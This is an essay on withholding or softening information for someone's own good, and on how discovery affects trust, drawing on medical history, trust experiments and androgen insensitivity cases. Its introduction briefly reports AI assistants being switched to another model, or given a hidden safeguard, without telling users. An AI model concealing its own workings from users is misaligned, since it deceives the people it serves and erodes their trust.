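# What happens to trust when people discover that information was withheld or softened for their own good

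## Protective withholding, trust and the effect of finding out

Protective withholding means keeping information from someone in the belief that they are better off without it. It has a long history in medicine and is common in offices and governments. It mostly depends on the person not noticing, so what happens when they do matters a good deal.

Suppose a woman asks her doctor whether her lung scan showed anything. It showed a shadow that he thinks is cancer, but her daughter is getting married in two weeks and he wants her to enjoy the wedding, so he tells her the scan was clear. A month later she reads the radiologist's report. She may well see that he meant to be kind, but she could still trust him less, stop following the treatment he prescribes or stop asking him questions, and any of these could happen without the others.

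Doctors once defended this sort of answer openly. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* (2016), a paper in medical ethics, quotes a doctor named Collins, who wrote in 1927 that every physician "should cultivate lying as a fine art". Western medicine slowly moved away from that view in the second half of the twentieth century, and Britain's Supreme Court has since held that women have a right to hear about any material risk. But *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* (2025) notes that people still accept some withholding by doctors, usually on the grounds that full information would make patients anxious or that they would not understand it. Employers and public-health officials give similar reasons. The question has lately arisen with AI assistants too, after OpenAI's ChatGPT moved emotional conversations to another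 model without telling users, and users learned of a hidden safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Silence, softening and lies

The doctor in the example had several ways of keeping the shadow from his patient, or of putting it off:

- He could have said nothing about the scan and hoped that she would not ask. This is plain silence.
- He could have told her that there was a small mark worth keeping an eye on, while believing that it was cancer. This is softening: giving a milder or more hopeful account than the speaker believes, without saying so.
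- He could have told her, truthfully, that her heart looked fine, and let her conclude that the rest did too. This is a misleading true statement.
- He could have told her that the scan was clear, as he did. This is a lie, and because he told it for her benefit, on an assumption about what she would want, it is a paternalistic lie.
- He could have told her that he had the result and would rather go through it with her after the wedding. This is announced withholding. She lacks the information but knows that she lacks it.

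Discovery is the moment a person learns, from any source, that someone withheld or softened something.

People disagree about how much it matters whether someone lied or withheld information. Dental Protection, which advises dentists, points out that a false statement and the omission of important information can have exactly the same effect on the patient. It treats what the dentist knew, and why the dentist acted, as further questions. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* describes the intuition that silence is more excusable than a lie as puzzling. Silence may be no more excusable ethically, but the difference probably matters in practice once someone finds out. A person who catches a lie can point to a false statement, whereas silence leaves room for other explanations, such as that the clinician forgot, was waiting for a second opinion, or thought the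 hospital had written.

If a doctor tells patients that he is postponing their results, they have no deception to discover later. But if he postpones only bad results, patients will soon work out what a postponement means, and the announcement will give the news away. Postponing results openly protects patients only if he sometimes postpones good results too.

People withhold information to protect the hearer, somebody else, or themselves, and one answer can do all three. A surgeon writing for Physicians Practice (2026) describes a patient's son asking whether his father had received any blood products during an operation. The surgeon considered the patient's wishes, the rapport between father and son, and his own legal exposure if he told the truth. He called the lie he was considering "a good lie". By his account, he put the patient's wishes first, and he probably did. But if the son ever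 finds out, he will have to guess how much each reason mattered, and a doctor who dreads a conversation also has a reason to believe that the other person is better off without it.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

"Trust" covers several things, and finding out that information was withheld or softened need not damage all of them. The usual starting point is a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. The paper attributes that willingness partly to the truster's own disposition and partly to three qualities the truster sees in the other person.

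Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues argue that the three can vary separately. In one of their examples, which is close to the subject of this report, a capable manager is loyal to one employee but shows little integrity with everyone else. The employee has good reason to count on the manager's goodwill but also to wonder how long it will last.

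Three details of the model are relevant when a patient discovers that information was withheld. First, integrity depends on principles the truster finds acceptable, so a patient who agrees that doctors should spare people bad news may find no breach of integrity in a doctor who does it. Lipkin, a doctor, describes one such patient in his 1979 article *On Telling Patients the Truth*, a philosopher with cancer who said that he wanted the truth about his illness but that cancer was the one thing he would not want to know about. Second, Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when there is little evidence of benevolence, and that benevolence matters more as the relationship goes on. The same lie should therefore damage trust in a new consultant more than trust in a family doctor the patient has seen for twenty years. Third, they separate trust from cooperation,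 because people cooperate with those they distrust when they have no alternative. A patient who keeps taking her tablets after a discovery may have no other specialist within reach, so adherence, meaning how far a patient follows an agreed treatment, is weak evidence of trust.

A kind deception is evidence that a person means well but that their word is unreliable, so it can affect trust in their benevolence and trust in their integrity differently. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, argue that earlier research missed this because nearly all the lies it examined were selfish, so nobody could tell whether people were reacting to the deception or to the selfishness. In their fourth experiment, which separated the two kinds of trust, they showed 457 online participants the record of a stranger who had reported the result of a coin flip to four different partners. Each time, the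 partner would end up with 25 cents if the stranger told the truth and a dollar if the stranger lied. Some participants saw a stranger who had lied all four times, and others saw one who had always told the truth.

The participants then played one of two games with that stranger. They were more willing to trust the kind liar with money than the truth-teller, but less willing to rely on the kind liar's claims. In the trust game, a player can hand over money, which grows, and the stranger may return some of it or keep it all. Here 57% handed money to the kind liar and 40% to the truth-teller. In Levine and Schweitzer's Rely-or-Verify game, the stranger makes a claim about a jar of coins and profits if the player relies on a false claim. The player can either rely on the claim or give up part of the possible winnings to check it. In this game, 37% relied on the kind liar and 57% on the truth-teller.

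This finding is limited in two ways. The truth-teller in the experiment was honest at the partner's expense every time, which is not much like a doctor who breaks bad news gently. And in an earlier experiment in the same series, where Levine and Schweitzer varied intention and honesty independently, lying by itself did not affect whether people handed over money. Good intentions made them more likely to do so, with or without a lie. A kind lie therefore earns more goodwill than a hurtful truth, but there is no sign that it earns more than a truth told with evident care.

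The size of the loss also depends on whom the liar is compared with. In a pilot study with different participants, 31% relied on a stranger they knew nothing about, which does not differ reliably from the 37% who relied on the kind liar. The kind liar lost the extra trust that a record of honesty earned, but was trusted no less than a stranger. For a doctor this is still a serious loss, because most patients presumably start out trusting their doctor much more than they would trust a stranger.

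The dollar in the coin-flip game was also an undisputed benefit, but the woman with the shadow on her lung may not agree that a carefree wedding was worth a month's delay. Experiments on paternalistic lies study this kind of disagreement.

### How a discovered deception spoils later reassurance

There have long been reasonable arguments for softening bad news. A *Valedictory Address* to Harvard's medical graduates in 1858 described a man with advanced tuberculosis who came to the speaker for an opinion. The man had concealed a letter in which his own physician asked that the opinion be given only to him. When the man asked whether he had tubercles, the speaker told him he did, and the man wept inconsolably. He died six weeks later, and the speaker never doubted that his plain answer had helped to kill him. *The Medical Conscience* (1906), an editorial, called it brutal to tell patients outright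 that they were dying. It added that a doctor could honestly leave some hope, because cancers occasionally end well and diagnoses are occasionally wrong.

Richard Cabot, a Boston physician, argued against lying to patients for their own good in a 1903 essay on truth and falsehood in medicine. He observed that doctors readily condemned lies told for private gain, so the lies that needed examining were those told out of kindness. His own practice led him to think that many patients coped with bad news better than their doctors feared, and that any benefit from a lie was temporary. In his 1909 book *Social Service and the Art of Healing*, he still held that truth between doctor and patient is always preferable to a lie.

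The philosopher Sissela Bok gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Lying* (1978). According to EBSCO's summary, she weighed the good that a particular lie might do against the damage that deceit does to trust and confidence within society. She also answered the standard excuse that no doctor knows the whole truth. Lecture notes from the Society of Apothecaries (2023), a London medical body, contrast her view with that of Henderson, who thought truth was too vague to guide a physician and that doctors should instead aim to heal and avoid harm. Bok replied that a doctor can be truthful, by honestly sharing what the patient has an interest in knowing, even when the full truth is out of reach.

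Reassurance from a doctor is useful because it separates patients who are well from those who are not. If patients discover that a doctor reassures both groups, the reassurance becomes less useful to everyone, including the patients who really are well.

An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. A doctor has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have bad results. The doctor never makes a mistake and never gives bad news to a healthy patient.

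| Share of bad results the doctor softens into reassurance | Patients reassured | Of these, ill | Chance that a reassured patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 900 | 100 | 11% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Before hearing from the doctor, a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. If the doctor is always honest, a reassured patient has no chance of being ill. If the doctor softens one bad result in ten, the chance is about 2.4%, so occasional softening does modest damage. The chance rises to 11% if he softens half the bad results. If he softens them all, it stays at 20%, and the patient learns nothing from being reassured. In general, if a share *b* of patients have bad results and the doctor softens a share *s* of these, the chance that a reassured patient is ill is *sb* / (*sb* + 1 − *b*).

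The patients, however, do not know *s*. Before any discovery they mostly assume it is zero, so the doctor's reassurance comforts them completely, whatever he is really doing. After catching one instance of softening, they know that *s* is above zero but not how far above. They cannot tell whether the doctor has softened news once in his life or does it every week, and a cautious patient may assume the worse. Most of the harm falls on the 800 healthy patients, who are truthfully told "the scan was clear" and can no longer quite believe it.

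This also limits an argument in *The Medical Conscience*, which recommended suggestion, including deceptive suggestion, as a treatment for nervous disorders. Such suggestion depends on the patient's belief, and discovering the deception could weaken that belief.

Even if a single kind lie is very unlikely to be discovered, the risk grows with repetition, which is one reason to share Bok's doubt that even white lies are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that each lie has an independent 1% chance of discovery. The chance that at least one of *n* lies is discovered is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after ten lies, just over 50% after 69 and about 63% after 100. A doctor who weighs each lie on its own would see a negligible risk every time, even if he told so many that at least one was likely to be discovered.

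In practice, discoveries are not independent. A patient who obtains her file may uncover ten years of softened letters in an afternoon, while a patient with no file and no talkative relatives may never learn anything. The arithmetic also can't show how far distrust spreads, which only evidence can settle. The woman with the scan might disbelieve her doctor about cancer and still believe him about her blood pressure, or she might also disbelieve the next doctor.

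### Why the evidence is hard to get

Researchers who ask patients whether a doctor ever kept a diagnosis from them hear only from those who found out. Telling the other patients would cause the very discovery the researchers want to study. So nobody can say with confidence what proportion of protective withholding is discovered, or how the people who never learned of it would have reacted.

People who find out are not a random sample either. In Hektoen International, a doctor recalls a homeless man admitted with a hernia to the hospital where the doctor was a student. A routine examination found rectal cancer. The patient was already dissatisfied with what the staff had told him. Just before surgery, he told the student about two cleaners he had overheard. People who suspect something listen harder, ask more questions and send for their records, so some of the distrust that a study measures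 after a discovery may predate it. Complaints and court files over-represent angry patients, whereas surveys in a doctor's own clinic under-represent them because patients who walked out are no longer there to answer.

When a woman learns in one afternoon that she has cancer and that her doctor hid it, her distress alone doesn't show how much the concealment contributed. To isolate that effect, a study needs a comparison group who received the same news promptly and honestly. Even with that comparison, the delay itself could explain some of the difference, because someone who hears late may have lost a chance of treatment and may resent the lost time more than the lie. The Harvard speaker's story similarly can't separate the effect of telling the patient from the effect of his illness. The patient was already dying when he walked in, and nobody can know whether he would have lived a seventh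 week if he hadn't been told.

It can be hard to establish that someone softened the truth, because softening depends on what the speaker believed at the time. CMDA's *The Point of Medicine*, a physician's post for an association of Christian doctors and dentists, warns that when a confident prognosis turns out wrong, the family may take an honest mistake for a lie. Some people who report being deceived will therefore be describing an error. A doctor who did soften a prognosis also benefits from this confusion, because he can always say he was uncertain.

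Experimenters can avoid most of these problems because they decide who deceives whom, reveal the deception to participants chosen at random, and know exactly what the deceiver knew. But the participants are strangers to each other, and the stakes in Levine and Schweitzer's work were a dollar or two.

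## Experiments on lies told for the hearer's benefit

Most protective lies give the hearer one good thing but deprive them of another, unlike the lies in Levine and Schweitzer's coin-flip game, which simply won the hearer a dollar. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, tested lies that involve this kind of tradeoff in seven experiments with a total of 2,260 participants. People disliked these lies and thought badly of the liars, even when the lie got participants what they wanted.

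Lupoli and colleagues distinguish paternalistic lies, in which the liar has to guess what the hearer would prefer, from unequivocal prosocial lies, which both sides know to be in the hearer's interest. *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Levine works, gives the example of an oncologist who sugarcoats a prognosis. The same words are an unequivocal prosocial lie if the patient had already asked the doctor to soften any bad news, and a paternalistic one if the doctor doesn't know what the patient wants.

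Most real lies probably fall somewhere in between. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018), the dissertation that reprints the seven experiments, describes a pilot study in which 90 people recalled someone lying to help or protect somebody else. Of these, 36% said the liar had only assumed the lie was for the best, and the rest said the liar had known it was.

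### A coin flip with two equally good prizes

The third experiment, with 534 people online, is the clearest example of the method. Each participant believed that they were playing with an anonymous "sender", though in fact a computer produced the messages. The game went like this:

1. A computer simulated a coin flip, and only the sender knew how the coin had landed.
2. The sender told the participant either that it had landed on heads or that it had landed on tails.
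3. The participant chose heads or tails. The choice would determine a prize, but the participant did not know what the prizes were.
4. The participant then saw everything the sender had known. The coin had landed on heads, a correct choice led to one prize and a wrong choice to another, and almost all players follow the sender's message. The sender could therefore steer the participant towards either prize, and earned nothing in either case.
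5. The participant rated the sender from 1 to 7 on qualities such as caring, selfish, trustworthy and ethical, and reported how happy and grateful they felt.

One prize was a lottery ticket with a chance to win $10 that day, and the other was a ticket with a chance to win $30 in three months. In earlier tests, people had typically regarded $10 now and $30 later as equally good. The truth led to the $10 ticket for half the participants and to the $30 ticket for the other half, so the results could not depend on which prize came with the lie. A sender who lied had decided, without asking, which prize the participant should have.

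Participants rated honest senders 5.40 for moral character on average, and senders who lied 3.67. The difference divided by the typical spread of individual answers, known as *d*, was 1.40, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Participants also felt much less happy and grateful when the sender lied (3.06) than when the sender was honest (5.28).

Three other experiments compared honest senders with paternalistic liars in the same way, and the liar did worse every time.

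| Experiment | Prizes | Honest sender's score | Liar's score | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safer gamble or a riskier one | 4.94 | 3.62 | 1.20 |
| 2 | A McDonald's gift card or a Whole Foods one | 5.26 | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| 3 | $10 today or $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 | 1.40 |
| 5 | $17.50 today or $30 in three months | 5.28 | 4.52 | 0.67 |

Some participants in the third experiment played a version in which the lie was plainly good for them. They got one lottery ticket if the sender told the truth and two tickets for the same prize if the sender lied. Senders who lied scored 4.70 and honest senders 4.50, which is not a reliable difference, and participants felt happier after the lie than after the truth. The first experiment had a similar version, in which the liar scored 4.54 and the honest sender 3.99, a difference just short of statistical significance.

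Part of this contrast comes from how people saw the honest sender. Honest senders' scores fell by 0.90, from 5.40 when participants lost nothing through the sender's honesty to 4.50 when they lost a ticket, while the liar's score rose by 1.03. So about half the advantage of an obviously helpful lie came from how unkind the truth looked in comparison. The woman and her doctor might well disagree about whether telling her before the wedding would have been unkind.

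The game probably exaggerates how much people resent paternalistic lies, because the lie has no visible point. A participant who learns that a stranger lied to swap one decent prize for another may reasonably wonder why, whereas a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis two weeks before a wedding has an obvious reason. When Lupoli and colleagues put 148 people in the sender's place, 44 lied. Those 44 mostly agreed that they had chosen the message they thought was best for the other player, with an average rating of 5.32 out of 7, so some of the receivers' suspicion was probably mistaken.

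The sixth experiment used more lifelike situations, asking 388 people to imagine discovering that a friend, a colleague or a doctor had lied to them. In one story, a doctor tells a couple that the dying spouse may soon qualify for an experimental treatment, and the survivor later learns that the doctor knew this was impossible. Some readers learned that the doctor had discussed the couple's wishes and knew they wanted to stay hopeful, while others learned that the subject had never come up. Across the three stories, liars who knew what the hearer wanted scored 4.54 and those who had guessed scored 3.99, a *d* of 0.83. The liar had known the hearer for about six months in every version, so length of acquaintance can't explain the gap. No version had an honest doctor or friend, so the experiment can't show whether an honest person would have scored higher still.

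### Doubted intentions, lost autonomy and wrong guesses

Lupoli and colleagues had three explanations for the resentment, and in the third experiment they asked participants about each.

Participants doubted that senders who told paternalistic lies meant well. Agreement that the sender "was trying to do what he/she thought was best for me" fell by 1.85 points on the seven-point scale when the sender told such a lie, but rose by 1.32 points when the lie won the participant an extra ticket. People who think they would have been as well off with the truth apparently assume that the liar knew this too. Past experience with selfish liars may also make them suspicious.

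People felt that the liar had taken a decision away from them. Agreement with "The Sender violated my autonomy" rose by a full point after a paternalistic lie, but did not change reliably after a lie that won an extra ticket. Bok objected to deception on similar grounds. A paternalistic lie can limit a person's choices even when every option is decent.

People also thought the liar had wrongly guessed what they wanted, with agreement rising by 1.33 points. This is odd because the experimenters had swapped the prizes for half the participants, so a lie was no more likely than the truth to give someone the prize they liked less.

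Doubts about the liar's intentions mattered most, lowering the liar's character score by an estimated 0.62 to 1.06 points, compared with 0.10 to 0.28 for the loss of autonomy and 0.05 to 0.21 for the supposed wrong guess. These estimates come from correlations among answers each person gave in one sitting, and someone already annoyed with a liar may agree with any complaint offered. Still, the fifth experiment also supported the same three explanations.

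The fourth experiment examined the apparent wrong guesses. Before coming to the laboratory, 223 people said whether they would rather have $10 immediately or $30 in three months. They then played a version of the game in which the sender's message directly determined the prize, and rated their satisfaction with what they got. Satisfaction averaged 5.49 out of 7 among those told the truth and 4.65 among those told a lie. The lie reduced satisfaction about equally whether or not people got the prize they had said they wanted.

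Reactance is psychologists' term for the hostility people feel when somebody restricts their freedom. One sign of it is that people like an option less when somebody imposes it on them, which would explain both results. The $30 is worth the same either way, but people enjoy it less if a stranger tricked them into it. They also seem to take their disappointment as evidence that the liar misjudged them. If so, the woman with the scan might agree that she would have chosen the carefree wedding and still resent how she got it.

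Getting the preferred prize affected satisfaction more than honesty did, though (*d* = 0.96 versus 0.54). People who got their preferred prize through a lie scored 5.30, and people who got the other prize honestly scored 4.75, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### How far good intentions excuse the liar

If people mainly resent these lies because they doubt the liar's motives, then explaining the motives ought to help. It helped a little.

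In the fifth experiment, some senders attached a note that read "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Among participants who had been lied to, the note raised the sender's character score from 4.31 to 4.74, but it did not make them feel better or change how much they punished the sender. Participants could punish by taking away any part of a possible $10 bonus, without gaining anything themselves. On average, they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest senders. Participants looking back might have found the note sly. It also came with the lie, before they had discovered it, so the experiment did not really test what happens when someone explains a lie after being caught.

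In some versions of the stories in the sixth experiment, the liar explained the lie. For example, a friend said she had lied about her favourite dish because she wanted the reader to eat healthily. The explanation raised the scores of paternalistic liars from 3.89 to 4.08, a borderline result, and readers did not expect to feel any happier about the lie.

Perhaps readers did not believe the explanation. In the seventh experiment, 206 people read about a doctor, a financial adviser and a local official who had each lied for the reader's benefit. For half the readers, the narrator added that the liar had sincerely tried to do what was best. This raised average agreement that the liar had tried to do so from only 4.18 to 4.68 out of 7, and the liars' character scores from 3.53 to 3.76. The official and the adviser gained from the narrator's assurance, but the doctor did not, and his score works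 out at about 4 in both versions. Readers may already have assumed that a doctor meant well.

These experiments suggest that the excuse "I did it for your own good" helps liars little when they offer it themselves, and only modestly more when an impartial narrator confirms it. Liars did better when they already knew what the hearer wanted, which a doctor can usually find out by asking.

### Why kind lies raised trust in the trust game

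These results seem hard to reconcile with Levine and Schweitzer's finding that people preferred to entrust money to a kind liar. In one version of their trust game, a player could pass a dollar to a partner. The dollar then grew to $3, and the partner could return $1.50 or keep everything. Passing the dollar therefore made sense mainly for a player who expected goodwill from the partner.

In the first of Levine and Schweitzer's experiments, 121 people played a coin-flip game with a partner, learned whether the partner had lied to them, and then decided whether to pass their money to that partner. In the game, the truth gave the partner $2 and the participant nothing, whereas a lie gave the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. Of the participants whose partner had lied, 56% passed their money, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth. In another experiment, participants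 made the same decision about a stranger who had lied or told the truth to somebody else. Even when the lie had earned the stranger an extra 25 cents as well as helping the other player, 59% passed their money to the liar, compared with 36% for an honest stranger.

These lies differ from the paternalistic ones mainly in how clearly they benefit the hearer. Everyone prefers a dollar to nothing, so a lie that secures the dollar is good evidence of kindness. A lie that swaps $10 now for $30 later is hardly evidence of the liar's motives, so participants judged it by their general dislike of lying. Lupoli and colleagues demonstrated this by varying the benefit within a single game. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* notes that people can welcome deception when they agree that it leaves them better off.

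The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Passing money in the trust game mostly reflects benevolence-based trust, while Lupoli and colleagues' character score combined words about kindness with words about honesty, so it couldn't separate the two. An obviously helpful lie raises trust in the liar's goodwill but lowers trust in the liar's word, as the earlier coin-flip results showed. A paternalistic lie presumably lowers both, since participants doubted the liar's goodwill too. This is an inference, because Lupoli and colleagues did not have anyone play the trust game or the jar-of-coins game against a paternalistic liar.

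Levine and Schweitzer anticipated some of this, citing Wang and Murnighan (2013), who found that people may see little benevolence in some lies meant to help, such as a lie to a medical patient, and may trust the liar less as a result.

### Lies that prevent unnecessary harm

In three studies reported in *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014), people judged those who told prosocial lies to be more moral than those who told the truth. Levine has since argued that people accept deception when they think it prevents unnecessary harm, which is roughly the hurt caused by a truth the hearer could not use.

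Levine and Schweitzer imagine a husband who tells his wife she looks great in an unflattering dress. The lie is probably kind if they are on holiday and she has nothing else to wear, but it seems much less kind if she could easily change and he is merely impatient. Lupoli and colleagues suggest that most people would approve of falsely telling a bride she is beautiful on her wedding day, but would disagree about telling a woman the same lie on an ordinary day.

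By this standard, a lot depends on what the woman with the scan could have done with the news. If a fortnight's delay made no medical difference, her doctor can say that telling her before the wedding would have hurt her for nothing. The second fortnight is harder to defend, and he can't use the argument if she had decisions to make, such as whether to sign a new lease or ask her sister to fly over.

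A lie isn't necessarily acceptable to others just because the liar believed the truth would be useless. In the seventh experiment, an official denied a security threat, and the narrator explained that the official believed the public could do nothing about it. Readers who knew this still gave the official only 3.65 out of 7, up from 3.27. They may have thought they could have done something, such as staying at home, or they may have wanted to judge that for themselves. A harm that seems unnecessary to the person holding the information can therefore seem quite different to others.

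### Whether trust recovers

In *Promises and Lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied in a laboratory how trust recovers after it has been harmed, with and without deception. A consistent run of good behaviour effectively restored trust damaged by bad behaviour alone, but when the same bad behaviour came with deception, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise and an apology as well. A promise to change could speed up recovery considerably, but less so after deception.

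"Never" here means within the length of an experiment, which is much shorter than a twenty-year relationship with a family doctor. The lies were also selfish. Levine and Schweitzer describe them as exploiting others for financial gain, so the injured player had to forgive a loss as well as a lie.

It is unclear how much of this applies to protective lies. In one of their later experiments, Levine and Schweitzer asked people how much they trusted strangers who had acted selfishly or generously, and who had either lied or been honest. Selfish strangers scored 1.73 out of 7 if they had lied and 2.18 if they had been honest. Generous strangers scored 4.68 if they had lied and 4.71 if they had been honest. This suggests that lying lowers trust mainly when the motive is already bad. But in a very similar experiment with a smaller sample, lying lowered stated trust by about 0.4 points whether the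 motive was generous or selfish.

If hearers accept that a protective lie was generous, trust may recover more easily than it did after the selfish lies studied in 2006. But hearers of paternalistic lies often don't see them as generous. None of these experiments followed such a lie with an apology or a promise and then measured trust again, so anyone who claims that patients will or won't forgive a well-meant lie is extrapolating.

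A promise may work less well after a lie because it is one more statement from someone whose statements are in doubt. If the doctor with the lung scan promises to tell the woman everything from now on, he is asking her to rely on his word when she no longer trusts it.

Good behaviour is also harder to recognise. A player in a money game can see at once whether the partner returned the money, but a patient whose doctor says her blood test is normal cannot see whether that is true. An honest reassurance therefore does not improve his reputation until something confirms it. He could let her confirm it sooner by giving her the laboratory report along with his opinion. Telling her unwelcome news promptly should also help his reputation, since a doctor who softens results would not have volunteered it.

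### Misleading truths and open refusals

All seven experiments on paternalistic lies used false statements. Someone who wants to protect another person can often mislead them with a true statement instead, which researchers call paltering.

In *Artful paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser, Gino and colleagues (2017) studied negotiators who paltered, meaning that they misled people with true statements. Those who paltered tended to point out that their words had been true, whereas the people they misled tended to judge them by the false impression. Paltering also put negotiators' reputations at risk, and people judged a misleading truth more harshly if it answered a direct question. Negotiators usually have selfish motives, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital, but doctors and patients would probably disagree in the same way. A doctor can tell himself that he never lied, while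 his patient remembers asking about her scan and coming away reassured.

Openly refusing to answer avoids deception, but John, Barasz and Norton (2016) found that people who declined to disclose something unflattering could make a worse impression than people who admitted it. Lupoli and colleagues suggest testing this result against paternalistic lies. An observer who hears a refusal may imagine something worse than the truth, and the refusal itself can seem untrustworthy.

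In those experiments, however, people were hiding facts about themselves, and observers had good reason to suspect them of protecting their own image. A doctor who tells a patient that he has her result but would like to discuss it after the wedding is openly withholding a fact about her. She may be more willing to believe that he means well, but she also has a stronger claim to the information because it concerns her own body. It is hard to say which would matter more.

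Refusing and lying also cost trust at different times. A refusal costs some trust immediately, and a lie costs trust only if the hearer finds out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a discovered lie costs four times as much trust as an open refusal. Refusing is then the cheaper choice once the chance of discovery is above 25%. A patient who can read her own radiology report will quite often be above that line, while the guest of a friend who lied about liking the soup probably won't be. (The calculation leaves out whatever the listener loses by not knowing, which is the same either way until she finds out.)

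### Strangers, small sums and immediate discovery

Participants in the games on paternalistic lies had only a chance of winning a prize, and the largest was a $30 bonus or a $25 gift card. Few people would care much about losing that. Larger stakes could make the resentment worse, because the liar has put something important at risk. They could also make people more forgiving, since a doctor who hides a patient's cancer has a better reason than a stranger who hides the result of a coin flip. The stories in the sixth and seventh experiments involved much more serious matters, but readers were predicting how they would react to a death or a security threat they had never faced.

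The players were strangers who would not meet again, and the researchers disagree about what a closer relationship would change. Lupoli and colleagues expect people who are close to resent lies told for their benefit less, because they trust each other to guess right about what is good for them. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that honesty may matter more as a relationship goes on, because it becomes a better sign of intimacy than kindness is. Mayer and colleagues' model implies that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship. None of the experiments here compared how new acquaintances and old friends react to the same lie, which could help to decide between these views.

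People in the games also learned the truth sooner and more fully than people usually do outside experiments. Within minutes, the experimenter told them everything, including what the liar knew and that the liar had nothing to gain. A patient who discovers the truth in her file a month later learns much less about her doctor's reasons. She has spent the month making plans based on a false result, and she may also wonder who else knew.

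Participants in these games rated the liar, and in some cases decided whether to punish the liar, hand over money or check a claim. They never had to decide whether to keep taking medicine the liar had prescribed, or whom to consult the next time they were in pain.

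## Patients not told their own diagnosis as children: androgen insensitivity and HIV

Some women with androgen insensitivity syndrome have had to make both of those decisions. Doctors misled them as girls about what was unusual in their bodies, then expected them to take hormones for decades. Many children who acquire HIV from their mothers are in a similar position, taking tablets every day without knowing why.

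### What doctors told girls with androgen insensitivity

A girl with complete androgen insensitivity syndrome has XY chromosomes, the usual male pattern, and testes inside her body that make normal amounts of male hormones called androgens. A mutation in the gene for the androgen receptor stops her body from responding to them, so she develops outwardly as a girl (Hughes, Davies and colleagues, *Androgen insensitivity syndrome*, 2012). She grows breasts at puberty and has a short vagina, but she has no womb, so she never has periods and can't become pregnant. Conn, Gillam and Conway (2005), in *Revealing the diagnosis of androgen insensitivity syndrome in adulthood*, put its frequency at between one in 13,000 and one in 64,000 births. In the partial form, the body responds to androgens a little, and a baby's genitals may look ambiguous.

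Doctors usually discover the syndrome when a teenager's periods fail to start, or earlier, when a lump in a small girl's groin turns out to be a testis. Surgeons have often removed the testes because of a small risk of cancer. The patient then needs oestrogen tablets.

To keep a girl from learning that she had testes, many doctors called them ovaries. They told one patient that she had a single "ovary" that might become malignant, and told another's family that her ovaries "had gone septic". The risk of cancer was real, so doctors could use this story to explain the operation, the tablets and the infertility without mentioning chromosomes. Doctors sometimes told parents more. In *Ethics in intersex disorders* (2000), Kirtane, a surgeon in Bombay, advised colleagues to explain the condition to parents who were educated and able to understand it, but she thought it most important to reassure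 them that their daughter would grow up as a "normal" girl who would not menstruate or have children.

The American gynaecologist John Morris did much to establish the practice with a 1953 paper based on 82 cases. He wrote that "it would be unwise to inform the patient of the true state of affairs", and that a doctor need only tell her she could not have children. He feared that meddling might cause a psychiatric breakdown or suicide. Medical ethics and law at the time recognised therapeutic privilege, which let doctors withhold information they thought would harm the patient.

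A theory about gender gave doctors another reason for secrecy. From the 1950s the psychologist John Money argued that upbringing largely decides whether a child comes to see herself as a girl. Clinicians inferred that any doubt in the parents' minds could unsettle the child, so secrecy became part of the treatment, according to *Fear of devaluation* (Alderson, Madill and Balen, 2004). *Complete Androgen Insensitivity Syndrome in Three Sisters* notes that Money himself recommended full disclosure.

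The practice still had defenders in the 1990s. One was Natarajan (1996), a medical student whose essay *Medical ethics and truth telling in the case of androgen insensitivity syndrome* won second prize in a Canadian contest. Natarajan argued that a patient could do nothing useful with the diagnosis, since her doctor could already offer surgery and advice on adoption, and nobody could correct the condition itself. Natarajan also argued that the shock might impair her reasoning, so silence would sacrifice some of her present autonomy to protect her future autonomy. In Natarajan's view, a doctor who did not mention her chromosomes was deceiving the patient but not lying to her.

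This is the familiar defence that the truth would cause unnecessary harm, and it depends on the patient having no use for the information. Conn and colleagues later found that a woman can use her diagnosis to meet others with the condition and to warn relatives who may carry the gene. In 2001, Natarajan disowned the essay as a guide to practice, explaining that she had written it as a debating exercise shortly after starting medical school.

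### Finding out in a library, and from a doctor

Sherri Groveman, a lawyer in San Diego, replied to the essay in one of the letters published as *Sex, lies and androgen insensitivity syndrome* (Canadian Medical Association Journal, 1996). When she was 11, she was told she had "twisted ovaries". The explanation didn't make sense to her, and at 20 she worked out the truth alone in a medical school library. She wrote that she finally understood, but that her relationships with her family and her doctors broke down. She avoided all medical care for the next 18 years and developed severe osteoporosis, which she blamed on the lack of care. Avoiding doctors is unusually dangerous for a woman whose testes have been removed, because the oestrogen she needs also protects her bones.

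Groveman agreed with Natarajan that the diagnosis was traumatic to learn, but said the lasting damage came from discovering the lies. She knows her own feelings best, but she learned about her chromosomes and the deception at the same moment, so their effects are hard to separate.

Readers of the medical literature may also mistake her case for two. Conn and colleagues cite the historian Alice Dreger's account of a woman who learned her diagnosis alone in a medical library, avoided doctors for 18 years and developed severe osteoporosis. The woman is almost certainly Groveman.

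Another letter, from an anonymous woman, describes how telling a patient that something is being withheld can do harm. In her mid-twenties she asked the geneticist on her case what was wrong with her. The geneticist would say only that some information had seemed too upsetting to pass on. She spent several months in terror before she found a doctor who would tell her, and then felt mainly enormous relief. The geneticist had not lied, but had let her know that the news was dreadful without telling her what it was or when she might hear it, whereas a doctor who offers to go through a scan after a wedding at least gives the patient a date.

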